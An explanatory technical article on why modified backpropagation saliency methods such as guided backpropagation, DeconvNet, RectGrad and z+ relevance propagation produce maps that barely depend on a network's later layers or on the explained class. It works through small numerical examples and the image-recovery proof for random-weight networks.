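# Why modified backpropagation methods ignore the later layers of a neural network

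## Tracing a network's output back to its input

Modified backpropagation methods try to explain why a neural network gave an image a particular label. They start from the network's score for that label and send a signal backward one layer at a time until every pixel has a number. The result is a saliency map, whose bright pixels should be the ones that mattered for the label. Ordinary backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, can also produce such a map, but the result tends to look like noise. The modified methods change the backward rules and produce much cleaner maps, often with the outline of the animal or object plainly visible. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) mentions uses of these methods that range from whale recordings to locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

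Many of these clean maps depend very little on the network's later layers, the ones nearest the output, which the backward pass goes through first. Understanding why this is odd and how it can happen takes a picture of what a network computes and a little linear algebra.

### From pixels to logits

Most experiments on this subject use VGG-16, a network described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Its output is 1,000 numbers, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network has sixteen layers with adjustable weights. The first thirteen are convolutional, and the last three, called fc1, fc2 and fc3, are fully connected.

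Every layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. All but the last then apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Write $x$ for the image as one long list of numbers, $W_l$ for the weight matrix of layer $l$, and $h_l$ for that layer's output. With $h_0 = x$ and $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ for ReLU,

$$h_l = [W_l h_{l-1}]^+ , \qquad f(x) = W_n h_{n-1}.$$

Real layers also add constants called biases, which Sixt and colleagues fold into the weight matrices. Nothing below depends on the biases. Each entry of $h_l$ is the output of one unit. A unit whose weighted sum is negative outputs zero and is inactive for that image. The entries of $f(x)$ are the logits, the raw class scores. A final function, softmax, turns them into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

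In a fully connected layer, each unit has its own weight for every number in the previous layer. A convolutional unit has weights only for a small patch of its input, and many units share the same weights, applying them at different positions. This shared set of weights is called a filter. Filters in VGG-16 cover 3 by 3 positions, and there are 64 filters in the first layer and 512 in each of the last convolutional layers.

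A convolution is still a matrix multiplication. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, works through a small case: a 2 by 2 filter on a 3 by 3 image. If the filter has entries $a, b$ in its top row and $c, d$ in its bottom row, and the nine pixels stand in a single column, then the layer is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} a&b&0&c&d&0&0&0&0\\ 0&a&b&0&c&d&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&a&b&0&c&d&0\\ 0&0&0&0&a&b&0&c&d\end{pmatrix}.$$

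Each row is one position of the filter, and its zeros are the pixels outside the patch. The fifth column belongs to the centre pixel and has no zeros, because that pixel lies in all four patches. The backward pass uses the transpose $W^T$, which is the matrix flipped over its diagonal. The same filter therefore defines both the forward and the backward pass, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. In the backward pass, the centre pixel receives a signal from all four outputs, and a corner pixel receives a signal from only one.

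VGG-16 also has five max-pooling steps, each of which halves the grid's height and width by keeping only the largest number in each 2 by 2 window. The last step leaves a 7 by 7 grid with 512 values at each position, and these 25,088 numbers are the input to fc1. For any one image, pooling is also equivalent to multiplying by a matrix, with a single 1 in each row at the position of the largest number in the window.

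### The gradient as a product of matrices

The simplest saliency map, the gradient map, comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). If a model were linear, its score for a class would be a weighted sum of pixels, and the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class's logit with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues computed these derivatives in one backward pass and plotted the largest absolute value over the three colour channels at each pixel. They used logits, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

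For a ReLU network the derivatives have a neat form. Let $M_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is active on this image and a 0 for each inactive one. This is the forward mask. Multiplying by $M_l$ does the same job as ReLU, so the logits are

$$f(x) = W_n M_{n-1} W_{n-1} \cdots M_1 W_1\, x .$$

As long as a small change to the image leaves the same units active, the masks stay fixed and the network behaves exactly like one big matrix. Now let $v_k$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 in position $k$, which selects class $k$. The gradient of logit $k$ is the transpose of the big matrix applied to that vector:

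$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1\, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^T M_{n-1}\, W_n^T v_k .$$

The matrices in this product act from right to left. $W_n^T v_k$ is row $k$ of the last weight matrix. In VGG-16, this row has 4,096 entries, one for each unit of fc2. The mask $M_{n-1}$ sets the entries of inactive units to zero. Then $W_{n-1}^T$ carries the signal back one more layer, and so on down to the pixels. Each max-pooling layer adds its own matrix, which sends each signal back to the unit that had the largest value in its window.

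A network with two pixels, three hidden units and two classes is small enough to do by hand. Let

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\2&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden sums are 1, 3 and −1, so the third unit is inactive and the logits are 4 and −1. For the first class, the backward pass starts from $(1,1,2)$. The mask zeroes the third entry, giving $(1,1,0)$, and multiplying by $W_1^T$ gives the gradient $(2,0)$. Increasing the first pixel therefore raises the score at a rate of 2, while the second pixel has no effect because its contributions through the two active units cancel. For the second class, the pass starts from $(2,-1,1)$ and gives a quite different gradient, $(1,-3)$. The gradient also depends on the values in $W_2$. For example, changing the first row of $W_2$ to $(-1,2,0)$ changes the gradient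 for the first class from $(2,0)$ to $(1,3)$.

That last step changed only the vector at which the backward pass began. Each forward mask depends on the image and the weights before it, so neither new weights in the last layer nor a different choice of class changes any mask. The last layer's weights and the class enter the formula only through the starting vector $W_n^T v_k$, and the product to its left is the same for all 1,000 classes. For the gradient, that product preserves enough of the difference between starting vectors for the maps to differ. If a map does not depend on the last layer, the backward pass that produced it must turn very different starting vectors into nearly the same result.

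### Direction and rank

"Nearly the same place" needs a measure. Software rescales a saliency map before displaying it, so the overall size of the numbers is irrelevant and only their proportions count. Cosine similarity compares two vectors in just this way:

$$s_{\cos}(a,b) = \frac{a^T b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

where $a^T b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If neither vector has negative entries it cannot fall below 0. The gradients $(2,0)$ and $(1,-3)$ from the example have a cosine similarity of about 0.32.

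Some matrices send every vector to the same direction. Take

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the matrix $C$ with rows $(2,4)$ and $(1,2)$, the second column is twice the first. $C$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, $(0,1)$ to $(4,2)$ and $(3,-1)$ to $(2,1)$ again. Every output is a multiple of $(2,1)$ because $C$ has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The input affects only the multiple, which can be negative, as with $(1,-1)$, which $C$ sends to $(-2,-1)$, or zero, as with $(2,-1)$. By contrast, the matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ has rank two and sends $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

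Matrices in practice rarely have a rank of exactly one, but they can come close. If the bottom right entry of $C$ is 2.1 instead of 2, the rank is two, but the columns have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Pictures made from those two columns would look the same. If the product of backward matrices in a network came that close to rank one, the starting vector would determine little more than the map's brightness and perhaps its sign.

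### The puzzle

Guided backpropagation is a popular method that modifies the ordinary backward pass by setting negative signals to zero. Sixt and colleagues replaced the weights of fc3 in a trained VGG-16 with random numbers. This changed the network's output but not the map from guided backpropagation.

Changing the class being explained makes just as little difference to the map. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) computed maps of a tabby cat photograph for the top class and for several classes picked at random. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. Other methods behave similarly. Sixt and colleagues tested one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, and found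 that its maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

The last layer, fc3, decides the class. For a given photograph, the 4,096 numbers that leave fc2 are the same for every class, and the rows of fc3 make one logit larger than another. Two networks that differ only in fc3 can therefore classify the same photograph differently, one as a cat and the other as a dog. If a method produces the same map for both, the map cannot explain the difference. The problem extends beyond fc3. Nie and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation map was almost unchanged even with random weights in all the fully connected layers, which hold about 124 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights.

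Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues prompted much of this work with a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the output and working toward the input, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, and the guided backpropagation maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no trained model.

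Sixt and colleagues confirmed that part of that result came from a bug in the 2018 code, which kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when early layers were random. Their own runs still show no change when only the last layer is random. Researchers also dispute what the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents custom tasks on which guided and ordinary backpropagation do equally well under a modified version of the test. Neither the bug nor the dispute explains why the maps ignore the later layers of VGG-16.

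Two mathematical explanations exist. Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation and the older, related DeconvNet perform image recovery, meaning that their backward pass approximately reconstructs the input image whatever class it starts from. Sixt and colleagues show that methods which pass back only positive relevance, the quantity that replaces the gradient in score-sharing methods, multiply non-negative matrices, and that a long product of such matrices approaches rank one. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) note in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that neither explanation covers the methods that the other explains, even though the maps look much alike.

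Both explanations concern two easily confused properties. A method is weight-insensitive if its map barely changes when someone replaces the weights of later layers, and class-insensitive if its map barely changes when someone chooses another class to explain. If a map stayed the same under every replacement of the last layer's weights, it would also stay the same for every class, because swapping two rows of $W_n$ has the same effect on the backward pass as swapping the two classes. But a method can be class-insensitive without being weight-insensitive. For example, a method that started from the sum of all 1,000 logits would produce the same map for every class, and that map could still change completely when the weights of fc3 did.

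## The modified rules: what each one keeps and what it discards

A modified backpropagation method can change how the signal passes backward through a ReLU layer or a weight matrix. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) groups the gradient map, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation into one class, whose members differ mainly in how they handle those two kinds of layer.

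One small network is enough to compare them. It has two pixels, three hidden units and two classes, A and B:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&-0.5\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\\-1&4&1\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden sums are 3, 1 and −1, so the activations are 3, 1 and 0. The logit is 2 for class A and 1 for class B.

### Changing the ReLU step

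Write $g_l$ for the backward signal that arrives at the outputs of layer $l$. The pass starts from $g_{n-1}=W_n^T v_k$. For the gradient map, with which Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by their influence on a class score, it then repeats

$$g_{l-1} = W_l^T M_l\, g_l .$$

This rule keeps the sign of every signal that the forward mask lets through. In the small network, the signal for class A starts at $(1,-1,1)$, the forward mask leaves $(1,-1,0)$, and the gradient at the pixels is $(-1, 1.5)$. For class B, the gradient at the pixels is $(7,-3)$.

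DeconvNet was not designed to explain a classification. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which input pattern had caused a particular activation somewhere inside a network. They set every other activation in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, undoing the pooling, applying ReLU and then applying the transposed filters, until they reached the pixels. Their rule is

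$$g_{l-1} = W_l^T\, [g_l]^+ .$$

Zeiler and Fergus applied ReLU on the way back because a layer's activations are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this ReLU step is the only difference from the gradient. The pooling step is the same because Zeiler and Fergus recorded the position of the largest value in each window, which they called a switch, and sent the signal back there, as backpropagation does.

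For class A, DeconvNet's backward ReLU turns $(1,-1,1)$ into $(1,0,1)$, and the map is $(0,1)$. For class B, the map is $(7,-2)$. Because DeconvNet discards the forward mask and this network has no pooling, any other image would produce the same two maps. In a network with max-pooling, the image affects the backward pass only through the switches.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, ran into exactly this problem. They had trained an image classifier with no pooling layers, and DeconvNet gave no recognizable structure for its higher layers. Their remedy, guided backpropagation, applies both the forward mask and the backward ReLU:

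$$g_{l-1} = W_l^T M_l\, [g_l]^+ .$$

A signal survives only if it is positive and arrives at an active unit. The forward mask now supplies the information about the image that the switches supplied before. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to block negative gradients because those belong to units that lower the activation under study. They also pointed out that neither DeconvNet nor their own method computes a true gradient. In the small network, the map is $(1,1)$ for class A, where only the first hidden unit's signal survives, and $(8,-2)$ for class B, where only the second's does. The −2 appears because the last step multiplies by the signed weights in $W_1^T$ and no ReLU follows.

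RectGrad, short for Rectified Gradient, has a stricter gate. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, argued that gradient maps look noisy because irrelevant features also get through the network's ReLU units. Their rule lets a signal pass only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold $\tau_l$:

$$g_{l-1} = W_l^T T_l\, g_l, \qquad (T_l)_{ii}=1 \text{ if } h_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}>\tau_l, \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

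At the pixels, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the input and sets negative results to zero. If the threshold is zero, its gate is the same as in guided backpropagation. For class A, the products of activation and signal at the three units are 3, −1 and 0, so any threshold from 0 up to 3 keeps only the first unit, and the map is $(1,2)$. For class B, the products are −3, 4 and 0, and the map is $(8,0)$.

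A fixed threshold of 3.5 would erase the map for class A but not the one for class B. Kim and colleagues avoid this by setting each layer's threshold to a percentile of that layer's products. The maps hardly changed between about the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero. They used the 98th percentile when comparing RectGrad with other methods. They also argued that the image recovery result for guided backpropagation does not apply to RectGrad, because the proof assumes a Gaussian distribution, which a product of activation and gradient does not have. They may be right about the proof, but Sixt and colleagues found that RectGrad's maps at the 98th percentile also ignore the later layers.

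### Changing the step through the weights

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to measure how much each pixel added to or took from the score, rather than how the score would respond to a small change. LRP starts with a relevance equal to the explained class's logit and should keep the total relevance the same at every layer down to the input, a property they called conservation.

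Conservation alone does not determine an LRP method, which is defined mainly by how it divides a unit's relevance. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, noted that a map assigning the entire score to the first pixel of every image would satisfy conservation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore list the conservation rule among the modelling choices that a study should report.

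The z-rule divides it in proportion to signed contributions. Let $R_l$ be the vector of relevances in layer $l$, let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from unit $j$ of layer $l-1$ to unit $i$ of layer $l$, and let $z_{ij}=w_{ij}h_{l-1,j}$ be the contribution of $j$ to $i$. Then

$$R_{l-1,j}=\sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{ik}}\,R_{l,i}.$$

For class A, the hidden units contribute 3, −1 and 0 to a logit of 2, and these contributions are their relevances. The first unit received 1 and 2 from the two pixels, so it passes its relevance back as $(1,2)$. The second unit received 2 and −1, so it passes back −1 times that, or $(-2,1)$. Adding these gives the map $(-1,3)$, whose entries add up to the logit. For class B the map is $(7,-6)$.

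These are the gradients from before, $(-1,1.5)$ and $(7,-3)$, with each entry multiplied by its pixel value. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved that this always happens in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLU and max-pooling. The proof works backward from the output. Suppose that in layer $l$ every relevance is already activation times gradient, $R_{l,i}=h_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}$, where $g$ is the true gradient. For an active unit, the denominator $\sum_k z_{ik}$ is the unit's own activation $h_{l,i}$, so the two cancel:

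$$R_{l-1,j}=\sum_{i\ \text{active}} \frac{w_{ij}\,h_{l-1,j}}{h_{l,i}}\,h_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}=h_{l-1,j}\sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,g_{l,i}=h_{l-1,j}\,g_{l-1,j}.$$

Inactive units have no relevance to pass on. A max-pooling unit passes all its relevance to the largest input in its window, which has the same value as the unit, so the identity holds there too. It holds in the top layer by the same cancellation, because the starting relevance is the logit. The identity also covers biases if each is treated as a weight from an extra input that always equals 1, but some of the relevance then goes to those extra inputs instead of to pixels.

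So the z-rule is the gradient map in another form and discards nothing that the gradient keeps. Sixt and colleagues do not count it as a modified method. Its denominators can come close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so Bach and colleagues proposed adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to keep the shares bounded. If a ReLU network uses the plain z-rule throughout, the cancellation in the proof removes this problem in exact arithmetic, because a unit with a tiny activation also has a proportionally tiny relevance. The $\varepsilon$ version is close to gradient times input when $\varepsilon$ is small.

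Bach and colleagues also proposed a second remedy, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. With $z^+_{ij}$ and $z^-_{ij}$ for the positive and negative parts of $z_{ij}$, the alpha-beta rule is

$$R_{l-1,j}=\sum_i\left(\alpha\,\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_k z^+_{ik}}-\beta\,\frac{z^-_{ij}}{\sum_k z^-_{ik}}\right)R_{l,i},\qquad \alpha-\beta=1 .$$

(The original formula has a plus sign before $\beta$ and requires $\alpha+\beta=1$. The version above is from later papers, so $\beta=-1$ in the original is $\beta=1$ here.) The two parameters set how much positive and negative evidence counts. With the common choice $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, the maps for the small network are about $(-1.33, 7.33)$ and $(3.33,-3.33)$. They add up to 6 and 0 instead of the logits 2 and 1. The first hidden unit has no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive ones, so it passes on twice the relevance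 it received. The rule conserves the total only where a unit has contributions of both signs.

Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ removes the negative part and leaves the z+ rule:

$$R_{l-1,j}=\sum_i \frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_k z^+_{ik}}\,R_{l,i}.$$

The $z^+$ rule keeps the positive contributions to a unit, rescaled to account for all of the unit's relevance, and discards the negative ones. For class A, only the first hidden unit contributed positively, so it receives the full relevance of 2 and divides it between the pixels in the ratio 1 to 2, which gives a map of about $(0.67,1.33)$. Class B passes its relevance of 1 to the second hidden unit. Only the first pixel contributed positively to that unit, so the map is $(1,0)$.

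### Two more routes to the z+ rule

Montavon and colleagues derived the same formula using calculus. LRP's rules had been mostly heuristic, and Deep Taylor Decomposition was their attempt to give such rules a theoretical basis. They look for a root point, a nearby input at which a unit's output is zero. Each input to the unit then receives credit equal to its weight times the difference between its actual value and its value at the root point.

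The inputs to a layer that follows a ReLU cannot be negative, so Montavon and colleagues choose a root point by searching along a line that stays within the allowed values. Along this line, the inputs with positive weights shrink toward zero in proportion to their values, while the others stay fixed. Each input's credit is therefore proportional to $h_{l-1,j}\,w^+_{ij}$, where $w^+_{ij}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Because the unit is linear between the root point and the actual input, the credits add up to the unit's relevance, and the result is the z+ rule. For example, the second hidden unit of the small network has weights $(2,-0.5)$ and an activation of 1 on the input $(1,2)$. Lowering the first pixel from 1 to 0.5 brings the sum to zero, so the first pixel gets a credit of $2\times0.5=1$ and the second gets none.

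The derivation assumes that a unit's relevance is a known function of the activations below it. This is true in a network with one hidden layer, a sum as its output and no positive biases. In deeper networks the function is unknown, so Montavon and colleagues replace it with a model that has the same form as in the one-layer case. The calculus therefore motivates the z+ rule in VGG-16, but the rule does not follow from the network's actual function.

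Pixels need separate treatment because they can be negative after preprocessing. For inputs without bounds, Deep Taylor Decomposition divides relevance in proportion to squared weights, $w_{ij}^2/\sum_k w_{ik}^2$. For pixels with a known range, it measures each contribution from whichever end of the range lowers the unit's sum the most. Neither variant can turn positive relevance into negative relevance.

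Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, came to the formula from models of human visual attention. They wanted to locate objects in an image by following a class back through the network, and they described the process as a random walk. The walker starts at an output unit and steps down one layer at a time, choosing unit $j$ from unit $i$ with probability

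$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{h_{l-1,j}\,w^+_{ij}}{\sum_k h_{l-1,k}\,w^+_{ik}} .$$

A unit's score is the probability that the walker visits it. Since activations are never negative, $h_{l-1,j}\,w^+_{ij}$ equals $z^+_{ij}$, and the transition probabilities are the shares in the z+ rule. Excitation Backprop starts with a total probability of 1 where Deep Taylor Decomposition starts with the logit, so the maps for the small network are $(0.33,0.67)$ and $(1,0)$, which are the same as before after rescaling. The starting value matters if a logit is negative, because Deep Taylor Decomposition then turns the whole map negative and Excitation Backprop does not. Zhang and colleagues also stop the walk at a convolutional layer instead of continuing to pixels that may be negative. As Sixt and colleagues point out, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and LRP with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ all use the same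 rule, so an explanation of why one of them ignores later layers should cover the others.

### Gates and fixed matrices

The table collects the maps for the small network. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the maps for the two classes.

| Rule | Class A | Class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (−1, 1.5) | (7, −3) | −0.84 |
| DeconvNet | (0, 1) | (7, −2) | −0.27 |
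| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (8, −2) | 0.51 |
| RectGrad, threshold 0 | (1, 2) | (8, 0) | 0.45 |
| z-rule | (−1, 3) | (7, −6) | −0.86 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (−1.33, 7.33) | (3.33, −3.33) | −0.82 |
| z+ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition | (0.67, 1.33) | (1, 0) | 0.45 |
| Excitation Backprop | (0.33, 0.67) | (1, 0) | 0.45 |

Guided backpropagation and the z+ rule give similar numbers here but get them in different ways. For a given image, the z+ rule multiplies by relevance matrices $Z^+_l$ that do not depend on the class being explained. They contain the shares, so none of their entries is negative, and the whole backward pass collapses into a single matrix:

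$$Z_1^+Z_2^+=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&1&0\\ \tfrac23&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&1\\ \tfrac23&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column is the map for one class, up to scale. Because the pass is linear, explaining a mixture of two classes gives the same mixture of their maps. The class therefore matters only to the extent that the matrix's columns are not multiples of a single vector. New weights in the last layer would change only $Z_2^+$.

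No such matrix exists for DeconvNet, guided backpropagation or RectGrad, because their gates depend on the backward signal. Suppose we use guided backpropagation to explain the sum of the two logits. The starting vector is $(0,3,2)$, the sum of the two rows of $W_2$, and the map is $(6,-1.5)$. But the separate maps for the two logits, $(1,1)$ and $(8,-2)$, add up to $(9,-1)$. The results differ because summing the rows first lets positive and negative signals at each unit cancel before the gate, while the separate rows pass through the gate before their maps are added. Reversing the sign of the starting vector does not reverse the map either. For class A it gives $(2,-0.5)$, not $(-1,-1)$.

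Each group therefore needs its own analysis. A theorem about the rank of a fixed matrix does not apply to guided backpropagation, which in effect uses a different matrix for every starting vector and whose matrices also contain negative weights. The image recovery argument of Nie and colleagues relies on the backward ReLU, so it does not apply to the z+ rule, which has none.

The gradient map, the z-rule and the alpha-beta rule with $\beta$ above zero belong to neither group. For a given image, they also multiply by fixed matrices, but these matrices have both positive and negative entries, and the maps for the two classes remain nearly opposite.

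All the maps in the table still depend on the class, so dropping negative signals is not enough to make a map class-insensitive. The two maps are more similar under the z+ rule and guided backpropagation than under the gradient, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.5, whereas VGG-16 produces near-identical maps. Part of the increase for the z+ rule is automatic because its maps have no negative entries here.

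The small network shows the class so clearly because it is narrow and shallow, with three hidden units and two relevance matrices. Under both rules, class A sends its whole signal through the first hidden unit and class B through the second, and these units have quite different weights. In a layer with hundreds of filters, each class would keep many units, and the sums over two large sets of filters may look much alike. With more layers, each map would also combine signals that were already mixtures. The proofs take width and depth to their limits: Nie and colleagues assume a very large number of filters, and Sixt and colleagues consider a product of infinitely many matrices.

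## Image recovery in a network with random weights

Nie and colleagues began with an untrained network because averages are easy to calculate when the weights are random numbers from a known distribution. A sum of very many terms is close to the number of terms times their average, so such sums are easy to approximate. An untrained network is also a clean test case because its weights hold no information about cats. If its saliency map shows a cat, the cat must have come from the photograph.

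### Three maps from one convolutional layer

The network in the proof has one convolutional layer with ReLU, followed by a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. Nie and colleagues count the input as a layer, so they call this a three-layer network. The convolutional layer has $N$ filters $w_1,\dots,w_N$ with $p$ weights each, so $p=27$ for a 3 by 3 filter over three colour channels.

Let $y_j=D_jx$ be patch $j$ of the image $x$. The matrix $D_j$, which contains only zeros and ones, extracts the patch from the image. Its transpose puts a patch back in its place and fills the rest of the image with zeros. For an image of four pixels and patches of two neighbouring pixels, $D_2x=(x_2,x_3)$ and $D_2^T(a,b)=(0,a,b,0)$.

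Each filter has one unit at each patch, with output $[w_i^Ty_j]^+$. Write $u_{ij}$ for the weight from that unit to the logit of class $k$, the class being explained. The logit is then

$$f_k(x)=\sum_j\sum_i u_{ij}\,[w_i^T y_j]^+ .$$

Only the class weights $u_{ij}$ differ from one class to another. Let $m_{ij}$ be the forward mask, which is 1 if $w_i^Ty_j$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Lemma 1 in the paper applies the three backward rules to this network. Apart from an overall scale, the maps are

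$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient map:}&\quad \sum_j D_j^T\sum_i u_{ij}\,m_{ij}\,w_i\\
\text{DeconvNet:}&\quad \sum_j D_j^T\sum_i [u_{ij}]^+\,w_i\\
\text{guided backpropagation:}&\quad \sum_j D_j^T\sum_i [u_{ij}]^+\,m_{ij}\,w_i .
\end{aligned}$$

In all three, each patch receives a weighted sum of filters, which $D_j^T$ places at the patch's position. Using the backward ReLU keeps the weights nonnegative, and using the forward mask excludes inactive filters.

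### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Suppose the class weights and filter entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. With enough filters, the inner sum for patch $j$ is close to $N$ times the average of $[u]^+\,m\,w$. Because the class weights are independent of the filters, this average is the product of the averages of $[u]^+$ and $m\,w$.

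Half of the class weights are negative and count as zero after the backward ReLU. The average over all of them is

$$E\big[[u]^+\big]=\int_0^\infty t\,\frac{e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,dt=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma .$$

This number is positive, and it is the same for every class because the weights, though different for each class, come from the same distribution and have the same average. From this step on, the map therefore doesn't depend on the class.

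For the average of $m\,w$, split each filter into a part along the patch and a part perpendicular to it. Only the sign of the part along the patch decides whether the filter is active. The perpendicular part points in any direction with equal probability, whether the filter is active or not, so it averages to zero. The part along the patch is a Gaussian number whose negative values the mask turns into zeros, which leads to the same integral as before:

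$$E[m\,w]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|} .$$

The average active filter therefore points along the patch. Multiplying the two averages gives

$$\sum_i [u_{ij}]^+\,m_{ij}\,w_i\;\approx\;\frac{N\sigma^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|} .$$

Guided backpropagation returns a copy of each patch, rescaled to a fixed norm, and $D_j^T$ puts the copy where the patch was. Patches overlap, so every pixel receives several rescaled copies of its own value. If all patches have the same norm and every pixel lies in the same number of them, the copies add up to a multiple of $x$. Theorem 1 states that, with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is computed for.

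The first published proof by Nie and colleagues mistakenly used the average over only the positive cases, $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$, for both factors. Half of the class weights and half of the filters contribute zero, so each average should be half as large. The corrected proof has $\sigma^2/2\pi$ instead of $2\sigma^2/\pi$. Rescaling the map removes this factor of four, so the theorem does not change.

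One-bit compressed sensing, a signal processing technique, depends on the same fact about random vectors. As the *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes, each measurement multiplies an unknown signal by a random vector and keeps only the sign of the result. The sum of the random vectors, each weighted by its sign, still points along the signal. In guided backpropagation, the patch corresponds to the signal, the filters to the random vectors, and the forward mask to the signs.

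### Why the gradient map and DeconvNet return noise

The gradient map keeps the forward mask, so its active filters also point toward the patch on average. But its class weights keep their signs and average zero, so the sum subtracts about as many active filters as it adds, and only random variation remains.

That variation has no preferred direction either. Reversing an active filter makes it inactive and leaves $ww^T$ unchanged, so the active filters account for exactly half of the variance in every direction, whatever the patch. The corrected proof of Theorem 2 does contain a small term that depends on the image, which Nie and colleagues show to be negligible. The term appears because the calculation keeps the component of each inactive filter that is perpendicular to the patch. The forward mask zeroes the whole filter, which makes the term exactly zero.

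DeconvNet has the opposite problem, because its weights are nonnegative but it lacks the forward mask. Its sum therefore includes the inactive filters, and filters that point in all directions average to zero. The sums at different patches are not quite independent, because they use the same filters with weights that are positive on average. But the part they share is identical at every patch, so it contains no information about the image. Theorem 2 states that both maps are approximately Gaussian noise.

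Guided backpropagation recovers the image because it has both a backward ReLU, which stops the weights from cancelling, and a forward mask, which stops the filters from cancelling.

Nie and colleagues checked this on a photograph of a tabby cat, using 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels with three colour channels and a stride of two. The weights were drawn from a truncated Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, while DeconvNet and the gradient map produced noise.

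### Eight filters in the plane

The cancellation is easy to see when a patch has only two pixels, because filters and patches can then be drawn as arrows in a plane. One example has eight filters of length one, spaced 45 degrees apart, and a patch at 22.5 degrees. Zheng and colleagues also use eight weight vectors in two dimensions to illustrate their more general theory.

A filter is active if it lies within 90 degrees of the patch. Four filters are active, at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees. They lie symmetrically around the patch's direction, 22.5 degrees, so their sum has length 2.61 and points exactly along the patch.

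Suppose these four filters have class weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1, in that order. The gradient map adds the filters at −45 and 45 degrees and subtracts the ones at 0 and 90 degrees. Guided backpropagation adds the same two filters but leaves out the other two. Reversing all four signs gives a second class with the opposite preferences.

| Map | Weights +1, −1, +1, −1 | Weights −1, +1, −1, +1 |
|---|---|---|
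| Gradient map | (0.41, −1), at −67.5° | (−0.41, 1), at 112.5° |
| Guided backpropagation | (1.41, 0), at 0° | (1, 1), at 45° |

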